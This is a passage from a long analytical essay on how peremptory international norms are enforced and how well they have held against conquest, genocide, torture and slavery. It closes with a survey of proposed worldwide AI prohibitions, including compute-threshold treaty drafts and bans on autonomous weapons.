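| Less patient government (discount factor 0.8) | 60 | Full exclusion is not enough |
| Exclusion starts four periods after the breach | 98 | Full exclusion is not enough |
| Exclusion ends after twelve periods | 97 | Full exclusion is not enough |

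The numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. A leader who expects to lose power within a year may care little about penalties that build up over a decade. Slow sanctions deter less than prompt ones, which is a problem when coalitions take as long to form as the one against apartheid did.

The last row shows a conflict between deterring a breach and ending one. States that promise to lift sanctions when an invader withdraws give it a reason to withdraw. But a state that expects sanctions to be lifted later has less reason not to invade.

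### Who pays for the punishment

So far we have assumed that the exclusion happens, but the states that impose it lose export markets and cheap imports. Suppose each of twenty states can carry out 5 per cent of the exclusion, so fifteen of them are enough to make a breach unprofitable. Joining costs each state 9 in today's terms. Successful punishment deters later breaches, and that deterrence is worth 12 to every state, whether or not it joined.

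If all twenty states join, each is better off by 3. But a state that expects sixteen others to join does better by staying out, because it gets the 12 without paying the 9. A state that expects only ten others to join will also stay out, since it would pay 9 towards a punishment that fails. A state gains by joining only if it expects exactly fourteen others to join, because its own decision then determines whether the punishment succeeds.

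Thompson calls this the sanctioners' dilemma and adds that other governments may see sanctions as a selfish attack and oppose the state that imposes them. Suppose that ignoring a breach would do a state 10 units of harm, imposing sanctions would do it 6, and foreign opposition would add 5. The state will impose sanctions if other governments support them, because 6 is less than 10, but not if they object, because the total harm would then be 11. Governments are more likely to support sanctions when the rule is clear and the breach is obvious, since backing a dubious action may hurt them at home and abroad.

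Thompson thinks states will punish more often than Guzman expects. A state may punish a breach because it fears the rule will otherwise collapse, and doing so can make it look both tough and law-abiding. Voters and industries hurt by the breach may also demand a response.

A dominant power can solve the problem alone if its share of the benefit exceeds the whole cost of enforcement. Some scholars think this is the main reason international rules hold. Their explanation fits the war over Kuwait, which the United States led and many other governments helped to pay for. It predicts that a rule will weaken when the dominant power declines or loses interest. It also predicts that rules will only weakly restrain the dominant power itself, which is the great-power case in the table.

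States can instead make punishment compulsory. Hathaway and Shapiro recommend this where outcasting is costly, and recommend including uninjured states where the injured ones are too weak to have much effect. After the bombings of an American and a French airliner in 1988 and 1989, the Security Council required every UN member to impose sanctions on Libya, and Libya eventually surrendered the suspects for trial. Hathaway and Shapiro doubt that Britain, Chad and Niger could have achieved this alone.

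They also observe that states seldom let uninjured parties join in punishing a violator without a ruling that a breach has occurred, because otherwise anyone could invent a breach. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, combines all these features. Its members can jointly suspend a violator's right to trade in the chemicals the treaty covers, and every member must then stop that trade with the violator. Peremptory norms have no enforcement system this complete, since a single veto in the Security Council can leave each state to decide for itself how much to spend on punishment.

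### A clear line and the refusal of recognition

Barry Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997) examines a similar problem inside countries. It treats limits on rulers as a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler who violates the rights of one group can survive if other groups stay quiet, and may share the gains with them to keep them quiet. Citizens can stop the ruler if enough of them act together, but they often disagree about which violations call for resistance. A constitution can help by marking the limits in advance. The ruler then obeys out of self-interest, because crossing those limits would unite the opposition.

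Peremptory norms could do the same among states. Governments can all recognize a violation of the ban on annexing territory, and each can expect the others to recognize it too. If this is right, an open annexation should draw a broader response than a proxy war that does equal damage, because states can dispute who controls a rebel group. Making it less clear what counts as a violation would also be dangerous, even if no state formally rejected the rule.

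In the example with twenty states, one government stays out because it expects only ten others to join. A clear line lets it expect more to join, so its own contribution is less likely to be wasted. But a clear line does not change the behavior of a government that expects sixteen others to join and prefers to rely on their contributions.

The duty to withhold recognition eases that second difficulty because complying with it, unlike imposing sanctions, requires almost no sacrifice from a government. Every state has the duty from the start, so none has to wait for a coalition to form. Recognition is also usually a public act, so a state that breaks the duty is easy to identify.

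Non-recognition can also reduce the gain from a breach. Banks and mining companies may avoid a seized province if foreign courts might reject the titles they buy there. Suppose this cuts the invader's gain from 100 to 70. Other states then need to carry out only 52 per cent of the exclusion to deter an ordinary state. Full exclusion would be just enough to deter the great power, which would lose 72 to gain 70.

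That margin is thin, and the reduction may be much smaller in practice. An invader that wants a naval base or a buffer zone can use the land without anyone's recognition. A large buyer can ignore the duty not to recognize the conquest, and a powerful state can trade its recognition for something else. Non-recognition is therefore best seen as an undemanding minimum that many states will keep up for decades, but that still needs more demanding measures behind it.

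### What the model leaves out

The model treats a state as a single decision-maker, but a ruler needs officials and soldiers to carry out an illegal order. In *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* (2013), Dragu and Polborn show how this dependence can make legal limits enforce themselves. Officials may refuse an order because they expect the ruler to fall one day and fear prosecution afterwards, or because they expect colleagues to refuse, which can make refusing safer. A law that everyone knows can shape both expectations without foreign sanctions.

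Fear of later prosecution helps explain the American torture memoranda of 2002. American law made torture a crime, and the interrogators wanted protection from a future prosecutor, though they had little reason to fear a trade embargo. The same fear gives a possible reason to try leaders for aggression even when their arrest is unlikely, because subordinates may worry more than the leader about what will happen to them after a change of regime. This fear will be weak where officials expect the regime to last.

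The model also leaves out belief. Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink describe how norms spread in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). Campaigners first persuade a few states to adopt a new norm. Once enough states have adopted it, others follow more quickly, partly for legitimacy and esteem and partly to belong. In the last stage, governments take the norm for granted and no longer weigh whether to obey it.

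"International Norm Dynamics and Political Change" suggests that a norm rarely starts to spread quickly before about a third of states have adopted it. Twenty states had given women the vote by 1930, more than eighty years after the Seneca Falls convention, an early American meeting on women's rights, and about forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. About sixty states supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines in May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. The United States refused to sign, and it had also been slower than New Zealand, Australia and Finland to give women the vote. These cases count against the idea that a norm needs the support of a dominant power, though neither norm required states to give up a war they badly wanted.

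A third of states is far below the "very large and representative majority" that the International Law Commission requires for a peremptory norm. A norm may therefore spread quickly long before it can qualify as peremptory. Finnemore and Sikkink also stress that some states matter more than others. A landmine ban gains little from the support of a country that neither makes nor uses mines, but the support of France and Britain, which made them, probably helped the ban spread.

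If a government has fully internalised the ban on slavery, it does not consider the gain of 100 from breaking it. Belief can also lead states to break such rules. A leader who thinks a neighbouring nation has no right to exist may accept a loss of 135, or 500, to destroy it.

The other large omission is error. As Thompson points out, sanctions should never happen in his version of the game, because everyone knows everyone else's costs and a credible threat always deters. Real leaders misjudge both the war and the reaction to it. A government that expects 40 per cent of the exclusion but suffers 90 per cent loses about 122 for a gain of 100. It would have been deterred if it had foreseen the full punishment. Clear commitments before a breach may prevent such mistakes better than harsher sanctions afterwards.

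### Who gains from the doctrine

None of this explains why states and lawyers support the special category of peremptory norms in addition to the particular prohibitions. To explain this support, Stephan (2011), in *The Political Economy of Jus Cogens*, examines who gains power from the doctrine and distinguishes three uses. As a "shield", it lets a state disregard an international obligation. As a "sword", it imposes duties on states that never agreed to them. As a "bootstrap", it lets a court claim jurisdiction that the parties did not give it.

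The Soviet Union wanted peremptory norms as a defence. Its jurists argued that socialist and capitalist states could coexist only if neither interfered in the other's affairs, and peremptory norms gave them a legal ground for rejecting rules that Western powers had made earlier. At the Vienna conference, the United States tried to narrow the draft article and lost by 57 votes to 24. After the Cold War, human rights advocates began using the doctrine to challenge governments. According to Stephan, it now gives judges, scholars and the staff of international organisations more power at the expense of elected politicians and officials, who usually have an interest in immunity from foreign courts.

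He predicts the doctrine will change again if power shifts. A stronger China could use it as the Soviet Union did, to argue that non-interference outranks scrutiny of its human rights record. He thinks China could also use the doctrine to reject some international economic rules.

Stephan's account fits much of the doctrine's history, including the objections of governments that wanted each state to have a veto over new norms. It fits court decisions less well. The ICJ held that a norm's peremptory rank did not give it jurisdiction in Congo's case against Rwanda, and it upheld Germany's immunity against Italy. Both rulings limited judges' power. The account also explains who invokes the doctrine much better than it explains why a government refrains from genocide. People can gain influence from a rule that also protects others, so showing who benefits does not show that the rule is empty.

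### Telling the explanations apart

Every theory of why states comply predicts a good deal of compliance, so researchers can settle the argument only with cases in which the theories predict different conduct.

Outcasting cannot deter a government from a profitable breach that it expects nobody to discover, but a government that has internalised the norm should still refrain. Secret torture programmes suggest that many governments have not internalised the ban on torture very deeply. The secrecy also counts against the most sceptical view, that such rules have no effect, because governments would then have less reason to hide their breaches. However, secrecy can also serve military purposes.

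If states comply mainly to avoid exclusion, those that depend heavily on trade should breach peremptory norms less often than self-sufficient states with similar ambitions. We would not expect this gap if states complied mainly because they believed in the norms. Sceptics predict that states with the same interests will behave alike whether or not a norm has gained peremptory status. Researchers could test this prediction by comparing conduct before and after a norm gained that status, but for most norms nobody can date the change precisely.

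Government statements and records provide another kind of evidence. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that norms prompt governments to justify what they do, as when the United States explained why it still needed landmines in Korea. A public excuse shows that a government expects others to care about the norm, but not that the government itself cares, so private records are more revealing. Minutes in which ministers discuss only the likely sanctions would support Guzman or Hathaway and Shapiro, while minutes in which nobody even raises the option of an atrocity that would benefit the state would support the theory of internalised belief.

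Thompson argues that a threat works best when no one has to carry it out, so the sanctions that researchers can observe come disproportionately from the hardest cases. Judging enforcement by how often these sanctions fail makes it look weaker than it is. But supporters of this argument could use it to explain away any number of failures, so they need evidence that particular governments considered a breach and gave it up because they feared the response.

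A change of policy by the dominant power may be the best natural experiment for testing why states comply. If the rules depend on that power's backing, other states should soon stop defending a norm that it abandons. If the rules depend on states treating the norm as a shared line, they should keep resisting violations as long as they expect one another to do so. If states have internalised the norm, their behaviour should change slowest. The American retreat from condemning Russia's invasion of Ukraine has begun such an experiment, but the simultaneous peace talks make its early results hard to interpret.

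## How well the norms have held

The American retreat is too recent to show much about how well the norms hold, but most of these prohibitions are decades old, and scholars have tried to count how often governments broke them before and after they became law. The counts are most reliable for conquest, because an invader cannot hide that it has taken a province, and much less reliable for torture, which governments conceal.

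### Conquest

Until the twentieth century, a state that won land in a war could lawfully keep it. In the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, governments renounced war as a way to settle disputes. Sixty-three states joined, and by the early 1940s nearly all of them were at war, so many people consider the pact foolish.

Hathaway and Shapiro think it worked. With 18 Yale law students, they went through every known case since 1816 in which a state gained territory during a military conflict. Gulf News' *Outlawing war, it actually worked*, a reprint of their newspaper essay, gives the results:

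| Measure | 1816–1928 | Since the Second World War |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of conquest | About one every 10 months | About one every 4 years |
| Average territory taken | 114,088 square miles a year | 5,772 square miles a year |
| A state's chance of suffering a conquest in a given year | 1.33% | 0.17% |

The world has about three times as many states as it did before 1945, so the fairest comparison is each state's risk of conquest, which fell by 87 per cent. States kept conquering their neighbours between 1929 and 1948, but they later lost almost all the land they had taken. China recovered Manchuria and Ethiopia regained its independence. The Soviet Union was the main exception, because Stalin insisted on keeping land as a condition of peace.

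Takeovers of whole countries show a similar drop. *The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal 2022) defines "state death" as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. From 1816 to 1945, a state died every three years on average, and about a quarter of all states died violently at some point. Since then, attempts to absorb a recognised country outright, such as Iraq's attempt to annex Kuwait, have been very rare.

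Nicholas Mulder objects to the choice of 1928 as the dividing line. His *Trade, Statehood, and Conquest* counts 21 transfers and exchanges of territory between March 1921 and April 1928, only two of which involved force. The United States annexed Kingman Reef, a shoal in the Pacific, and Lithuania seized the Klaipėda region on the Baltic, together about 1,100 square miles. Conquest had therefore almost stopped before the pact, and Mulder thinks the League of Nations deserves at least as much credit. This weakens the case for the pact, but seven years is a short trend, especially after an exhausting war, and neither the League nor the pact prevented the conquests of the 1930s.

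A more serious challenge comes from *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman 2020), which counts attempts to take even very small pieces of territory. It finds that attempts to conquer whole states declined, but attempts to conquer parts of states remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. Before 1945, a state that wanted land often started a war and then occupied a large area. Now it more often seizes a small area with few people and no garrison, and hopes the owner will not fight. According to New Books Network's *Dan Altman, "Taking Territory"*, Altman's 2026 book extends the data to 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024.

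Altman's results are compatible with Hathaway and Shapiro's, because states can attempt many conquests and still gain little land. But unlike them, he concludes that the decline of war explains the decline of conquest, and not the other way round. The law forbids taking an empty island just as it forbids taking a province, so a norm against conquest should have reduced both. Seizures of small, undefended places have not declined, which suggests to Altman that states are avoiding war rather than conquest itself.

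The norm's protection may also be uneven. Lemke (2025), in *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States*, studied only the developing world and included "territorial contenders", groups that control land without recognition as a state. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, gives Somaliland as an example. State death became less likely after 1945 for the contenders, but Lemke could not reproduce this usual finding for recognised states once the developed world was left out. This is a problem for explanations that credit the norm, because it is supposed to protect recognised states first. Alliances and wealth may explain more of the safety of rich countries than the norm does.

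Averages of territory taken are also sensitive to a few huge conquests. States took an average of 5,772 square miles a year between 1948 and 2014, or roughly 380,000 in total. Ukraine covers about 233,000 square miles. If Russia had annexed all of it in 2022, as it seems to have hoped to, that one conquest would have equalled about 60 per cent of that total. The fifth or so of Ukraine that Russia occupies equals about eight years of conquest at the post-war average, but less than half a year at the average for 1816–1928.

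### Nuclear weapons, trade and American power

Conquest did become rarer after 1945, but much else changed in the same years. Nuclear weapons made war between the states that have them far more dangerous. However, most states neither have nuclear weapons nor are protected by an ally's, and conquest has been rare in Latin America and Africa too. Nuclear weapons also do little to protect minor territories. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982 even though Britain had nuclear weapons.

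Trade gives a country access to its neighbour's oil or grain without an army. Schultz (2025), in *Holding the World Together?*, cites research showing that richer states, and those that depend less on natural resources, make fewer claims on territory. Mulder adds that bursts of conquest followed the slumps of 1873 and the 1930s. But trade was near a record level in 1914, when Europe went to war. Hathaway and Shapiro reply that the trade explanation relies on the law, since trade is better than conquest partly because a conqueror can no longer expect others to accept its title.

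American power is the third candidate. Ingrid Brunk and Monica Hakimi argue that the prohibition of annexation is a separate norm from the ban on force, because it governs who owns the land after the fighting stops. On their reading, a state may not keep even territory it took in lawful self-defence, which matters for the Golan Heights. Vanderbilt Law School's *The Prohibition of Annexations is Foundational to the World Order* summarises their view that American security commitments have historically maintained this prohibition and are now at great risk.

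The United States was not solely responsible for the norm against conquest. Newly independent states pushed the prohibition through the General Assembly in 1970 over the resistance of some Western governments. Latin American states had settled most of their border conflicts by the 1930s, and African governments agreed among themselves to keep the borders they inherited. The United States also tolerated some seizures of territory by its partners, including Israel's in 1967 and Turkey's in Cyprus in 1974. Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, questions the view that the norm is a post-war development, citing cases in which nineteenth-century empires refrained from conquest.

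The great powers kept trying to replace foreign governments even as states largely gave up annexing territory, which is the best evidence that something specific to territory was at work. The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke counted 64 covert and 6 overt American attempts to change foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. The Soviet Union sent tanks into Hungary in 1956 and installed a new government, but did not claim Hungarian land. Fear of nuclear war should have discouraged both kinds of interference. The norm against annexation could explain the difference, but so could the simpler idea that keeping a friendly government in place takes fewer resources than holding a province.

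Many borders may also need little protection from the law. Schultz estimates that in 2025, 80 per cent of neighbouring pairs of states had never disputed territory or had settled their last dispute at least twenty years earlier. Only 7 per cent, or 24 pairs, had an active dispute that had turned military in the previous two decades. If few governments want to move a border, the rarity of conquest is weak evidence that the norm prevents it.

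### Genocide and mass killing

Counts of mass killing depend heavily on definitions. Court rulings on genocide are too few to show a trend. Social scientists use wider definitions that usually include "politicide", the killing of people for their political loyalties. The Genocide Convention leaves out politicide, but the ban on crimes against humanity covers it.

Barbara Harff's *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003) examined 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. Genocide or politicide followed in 35 of them (28 per cent). Harff compared those cases with the rest and found that the risk was higher where a government had committed such killings before, held an exclusionary ideology, ruled autocratically or drew its leaders from an ethnic minority. It was also higher in countries with little foreign trade. The trade finding fits the exclusion theory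 of compliance, but open economies differ from closed ones in many other ways.

The timing of mass killings is hard to reconcile with the law having had a strong effect. The Genocide Convention came into force in 1951, but governments killed on a vast scale for decades afterwards. Indonesia's army and its allies killed at least 500,000 people in 1965–66, and between 1.5 and 2 million Cambodians died under the Khmer Rouge. The *Human Security Report* (2005) found that the number of genocides and politicides peaked in 1988 and had fallen by 80 per cent by 2001, despite Rwanda and Srebrenica. The end of the Cold War, when the superpowers stopped arming both sides of many civil wars, fits the timing of that decline much better than a convention written forty years earlier. International criminal tribunals began work only in 1993, too late to start the decline, though they may have helped it continue.

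The improvement has not been steady. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish project that has counted the deliberate killing of civilians since 1989, recorded about 14,000 such deaths in 2024, roughly a third more than in 2023. Its figures are minimums, and they exclude civilians who die in bombardments aimed at armed opponents or who starve in sieges.

Comparisons with the years before 1948 are even less reliable, because nobody collected such data then. Rudolph Rummel estimated in *Death by Government* (1994) that governments killed about 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, but his total includes 62 million for the Soviet Union, far more than most historians accept. No mass killing since 1948 has matched the Holocaust in both speed and scale. Events of that size are so rare that this might be due to the norm, the defeat of Nazi Germany, or luck.

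### Torture

The best-known study of torture, Oona Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), found that countries that had ratified the Convention against Torture did not have better records than comparable countries that had not, and sometimes had worse ones. The study covered 166 countries over nearly forty years. For torture, Hathaway scored the US State Department's annual human rights reports from 1985 to 1999 on a five-point scale. She suggested that a government could ratify to earn approval without changing its conduct, because hardly anyone would check.

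Christopher Fariss argued in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014) that organisations such as Amnesty International had come to look harder for abuse, look in more places, and classify more acts as abuse. A country whose police beat as many prisoners in 1999 as in 1985 would therefore get a worse score for 1999. Fariss built a statistical model that let the standard for abuse become stricter over time, and used Hathaway's torture scores as one of its inputs. In the corrected estimates, respect for human rights improved from about the 1980s, and ratifying the torture convention was associated with better treatment.

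Fariss measured the changing standard against records of mass killings and executions, which researchers revise as new evidence appears. He assumed that the standard for counting these killings had stayed the same. David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov objected in 2018 that the improvement he found depends on this assumption. His estimate of a decline in torture is based partly on a decline in killing, but a government can kill fewer people and torture as many as before. Fariss is probably right that raw scores exaggerate how bad things have become, but his estimates are less reliable on how much torture has fallen.

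Neither study measures the effect of the peremptory norm, because the norm binds countries whether or not they have ratified the convention. Comparing countries that have ratified it with those that have not can only show what the treaty adds.

Governments have changed how they torture. Darius Rejali's *Torture and Democracy* (2007) traces the spread of methods that leave few marks, such as electric shocks, forced standing and sleep deprivation, and links this spread to public monitoring. Interrogators evidently feared exposure, so the norm and its monitors had a real effect. But the change does little to help prisoners, and it makes their torture harder to prove.

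### Slavery

No country's law now allows one person to own another. Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, the United States in 1865 and Brazil in 1888. Saudi Arabia followed in 1962 and Mauritania, the last, in 1981. Most of these abolitions came before anyone could have called the prohibition peremptory, so the doctrine did little to bring them about. No country has since made slavery legal again, and the doctrine may have helped prevent that.

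Abolition in law is also incomplete. Katarina Schwarz and Jean Allain reviewed the legislation of all 193 UN members and reported in 2020 that in 94 of them a person could not be prosecuted for enslaving someone. Those countries had stopped recognising ownership of people but had not made enslavement a specific crime, although other offences, such as kidnapping, might cover some cases.

The most widely cited estimate of modern slavery comes from the International Labour Organization, the campaign group Walk Free and the International Organization for Migration. In 2022 they estimated that 49.6 million people were in modern slavery on any given day in 2021, 27.6 million of them in forced labour and 22 million in forced marriages. Their previous estimate, for 2016, was 40.3 million. They rely largely on household surveys in dozens of countries, extrapolated to other countries, and surveys are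 hardest to run where abuse is worst. For comparison, the United States had about 4 million legally enslaved people in 1860.

The estimate of 49.6 million uses a definition much wider than ownership, and private employers, traffickers and families are responsible for most cases, so it is not a count of breaches. A state can break international law by tolerating these cases, but the estimate does not measure how often states do so. The figure closest to the old meaning of a state's breach is the 3.9 million people the report found in forced labour imposed by governments.

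The norm has held very well against slavery as a legal institution but much less well against the practice. A prohibition therefore can't be judged only by whether governments still defend the banned conduct in public.

### Breaking a rule and denying it

Lawyers often judge a prohibition that way. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the ICJ reasoned that a state that breaks a rule but appeals to an exception within it confirms the rule more than it weakens it, even if the exception doesn't apply.

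The political scientists Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann, in *Things We Lost in the Fire* (2020), distinguish "applicatory" contestation, which disputes whether a norm applies to a particular case, from "validity" contestation, which disputes whether it should bind anyone at all. When a government claims it acted in self-defence, others can argue about what self-defence means, and the argument can make the rule clearer. But a claim that great powers may take what they need attacks the reason for having the rule, and if other states agree, there is no rule left to apply. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann also stress that for a norm to be robust, states have to follow it, build it into their own institutions and react when someone else breaks it, as well as voice support for it.

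Three American uses or threats of force in 2026 test the distinction.

**Venezuela.** On 3 January American forces bombed targets in and around Caracas, seized President Nicolás Maduro and flew him to New York to face drug-trafficking charges. The United States told the Security Council that this was a law enforcement operation against an indicted fugitive, not a war. This argument is weak because the UN Charter's ban on force has no exception for arrests on another state's territory without its consent. The Justice Department reached no definite conclusion about international law in its own opinion on the operation. President Trump also said that the United States would "run" the country for a time, which went well beyond an arrest.

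Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Uruguay and Spain jointly rejected the operation, and Russia and China condemned it. Argentina welcomed it. Most EU governments called for respect for international law but avoided saying that the United States had broken it. After the United States invaded Panama in 1989 and seized its ruler, Manuel Noriega, the General Assembly deplored the invasion by 75 votes to 20, with 40 abstentions.

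The Trump administration came closer to denying the rule when it pressed Denmark over Greenland, its self-governing Arctic territory. Trump wanted the United States to own the island for security reasons, and on 6 January the White House said that using the military was "always an option". The Charter forbids threats of force as well as attacks, though a purchase would be lawful if Denmark and the Greenlanders freely agreed to it. Trump's adviser Stephen Miller offered no legal case, saying instead that strength, force and power governed the real world. Trump told the *New York Times* that he did not need international law, although he also said that his administration followed it, depending on the definition.

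Denmark refused to sell. Leaders of six other European countries joined it in declaring that only Denmark and Greenland could decide the island's future, and several of them sent small military contingents there. Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs, but on 21 January he ruled out force and dropped the tariff threat.

**Iran.** On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. Trump said the aim was to remove imminent threats, and Israel called its attack pre-emptive. Both were claiming self-defence, as the United States had when it bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But American and Iranian negotiators had met in the week of the February attack, which makes it hard to believe that Iran was about to attack.

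Russia called the attack unprovoked aggression. UN Secretary-General António Guterres condemned both the attack and Iran's retaliation across the region. Spain opposed the war, and Norway's foreign minister said that a preventive strike did not meet the legal test. Britain, France and Germany said that they had not taken part, but condemned Iran's missile attacks on its neighbours. In March the Security Council condemned those attacks by thirteen votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. It did not condemn the attack that had started the war, although it had condemned Israel's 1981 attack on the Iraqi reactor, with the United States voting in favour.

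The attack on Iran was by far the most destructive of the three, but it had the most conventional legal excuse. The Greenland threats came closest to rejecting the rule and met the firmest resistance. States may defend a norm hardest when someone attacks its validity, but other differences between the cases could also explain the response. Denmark's defenders were rich allies with their own territory and trade at stake, and no fighting had begun. Iran had few friends in Europe, and many governments were glad to see its nuclear programme damaged.

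### Can a rule live on excuses?

Excuses may be weak evidence that a rule restrains the states offering them. In 1931 Japanese officers blew up a stretch of their own railway in Manchuria, blamed the Chinese and invaded in supposed self-defence. In 1939 Germany staged an attack on its own radio station at Gleiwitz before invading Poland. Neither government openly claimed a right of conquest at the time, but the rule they pretended to respect did not prevent either invasion. The prohibition still survived as law, and the victors relied on it when they gave land back and tried German and Japanese leaders for aggressive war.

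A rule can also lose its force when both sides stop following it. A 1936 agreement forbade submarines to sink merchant ships without first getting the crew to safety. Germany largely abandoned the rule early in the Second World War, and within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor the United States ordered its submarines to ignore it when fighting Japan. At Nuremberg, the judges found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the rule but did not count those breaches in his sentence, partly because the American navy had done the same.

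The survival of a rule therefore depends less on the excuse than on how other states respond to it. The rule keeps its old limits if they examine a bad excuse and reject it, but if they accept it, the conduct gradually becomes lawful without any state having to repudiate the rule. Before 2001, most governments were reluctant to treat attacks by a terrorist group as grounds for invading the country that sheltered it. Many accepted that argument when the United States used it in Afghanistan, and some later relied on it themselves in Syria.

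Silence is hard to interpret because governments may keep quiet out of agreement, fear or indifference. Over two dozen Arab and African states opened consulates in Western Sahara between 2019 and 2021. This implied that they accepted Moroccan rule, but they did not have to argue that annexation was lawful. Brunk and Hakimi fear this kind of erosion more than a sudden change in what states profess. In *Might Unmakes Right* (2025), Hathaway and Shapiro also warn that the norm they once credited with ending conquest may be eroding, and point to Trump's threats to take territory. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gave the same warning about a settlement that would leave Russia in control of occupied Ukrainian land.

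Schultz acknowledges that violations can strengthen a norm if they provoke a strong response. But he also cites a survey experiment in which prompting Chinese respondents to think about Russia's invasion of Ukraine made them more likely to consider force against Taiwan morally justified. The experiment measured opinions, not decisions, but it is direct evidence that one state's breach can make another's look more acceptable.

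### The missing comparison

The effect of peremptory norms is hard to measure because they bind every state at once, leaving no unbound countries for comparison. Treaties do allow such a comparison, which is how Hathaway studied torture. Researchers could compare periods before and after a peremptory norm took hold, but most of these norms lack a clear starting date. For conquest, the crucial years also brought the atomic bomb, American dominance and the end of European empires, whose effects are difficult to separate from the norm's.

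Even a perfect count of breaches would not measure all of the norms' effects. Fazal describes research suggesting that secure borders let bad governments survive. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could plunder his country partly because he did not need a strong army to keep his neighbours out. Outsiders who could not annex land also had more reason to meddle in civil wars, as South Africa did in Angola. Without the norm against conquest, there might have been more invasions but fewer failed states.

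More years of peace will not quickly solve the problem either. In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), Aaron Clauset analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Large wars were always rare and irregular, so a long gap between them could easily occur by chance. He calculated that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before researchers could distinguish it from the earlier pattern using the data alone.

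## Proposed worldwide prohibitions on AI and their legal standing

Campaigners for worldwide prohibitions on AI can't wait a century for better statistics on whether such prohibitions work. They also have to describe some of the systems they want to forbid before those systems exist, a problem that opponents of slavery and conquest did not have.

### What each proposal would forbid

In September 2025 two non-profit groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025). More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. They ask governments to agree on prohibitions, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026.

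The organisers give examples of possible prohibitions, though signing the call does not commit anyone to a particular one. Some would ban certain uses of AI, such as mass surveillance or letting a system pass as a human. Others would ban building systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, or systems that people cannot shut down immediately after losing control of them.

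Several of these examples would be hard to apply. A laboratory that told AI agents to design its next model could say it had authorised the improvement. The organisers also make existing agreement sound firmer than it is. They cite a 2021 UNESCO recommendation against mass surveillance and social scoring, which all 193 member states adopted. But the recommendation is not binding, the United States was outside UNESCO at the time, and China, which supported it, runs one of the world's largest surveillance systems.

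In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with large-scale risks, published a shorter demand, the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing AI that would greatly outperform all humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build such AI safely and controllably. Tens of thousands of people have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of the technique behind current AI.

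The statement does not explain how to tell, before a system is finished, that it will be superintelligent, so a developer could sincerely deny that it will be until the end of training. The institute has since asked governments for more concrete measures. After several leaders called for restraint at the UN in September 2026, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their words but argued that the urgency required practical solutions.

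The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, has drafted a treaty that avoids the problem of recognising superintelligence in advance. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would limit training by the number of arithmetic operations it uses, which engineers call FLOP:

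- above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model;
- between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, training needs approval and monitoring;
- below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model freely.

These limits would prohibit training another model on the scale of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, though people could keep using those models. By the institute's figures, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Their draft also forbids research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. The United States and China would lead an executive council, and member states would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and check what their owners use them for.

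A much narrower proposal would forbid states from letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The United States, the United Kingdom and France promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of that decision, and Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle in November 2024. The red lines campaign's version also covers other critical command decisions. That addition matters because a president with a few minutes to act may have little to go on besides an AI system's interpretation of radar signals, even if the system doesn't order the launch.

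Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. The red lines campaign would forbid using them to kill people without "meaningful human control" and clear human accountability. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended in 2021 that states ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and any that target people, and limit the rest to certain targets, places and times. It is unclear what the campaign would count as meaningful control, for example whether an officer who approves a hundred targets an hour has it.

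### Where governments stand

A ban on autonomous weapons has come closer to formal negotiations than any other proposed AI prohibition. Governments discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text.

Most governments arrived at the November 2026 review conference in Geneva wanting binding rules. In *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, Løvold (2026) reports that 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on 29 October, and treats the vote as evidence of broad support for international controls on AI weapons. A proposal before the conference was to finish a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to finish in one year, according to Bot Mutiny's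 *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Halfway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

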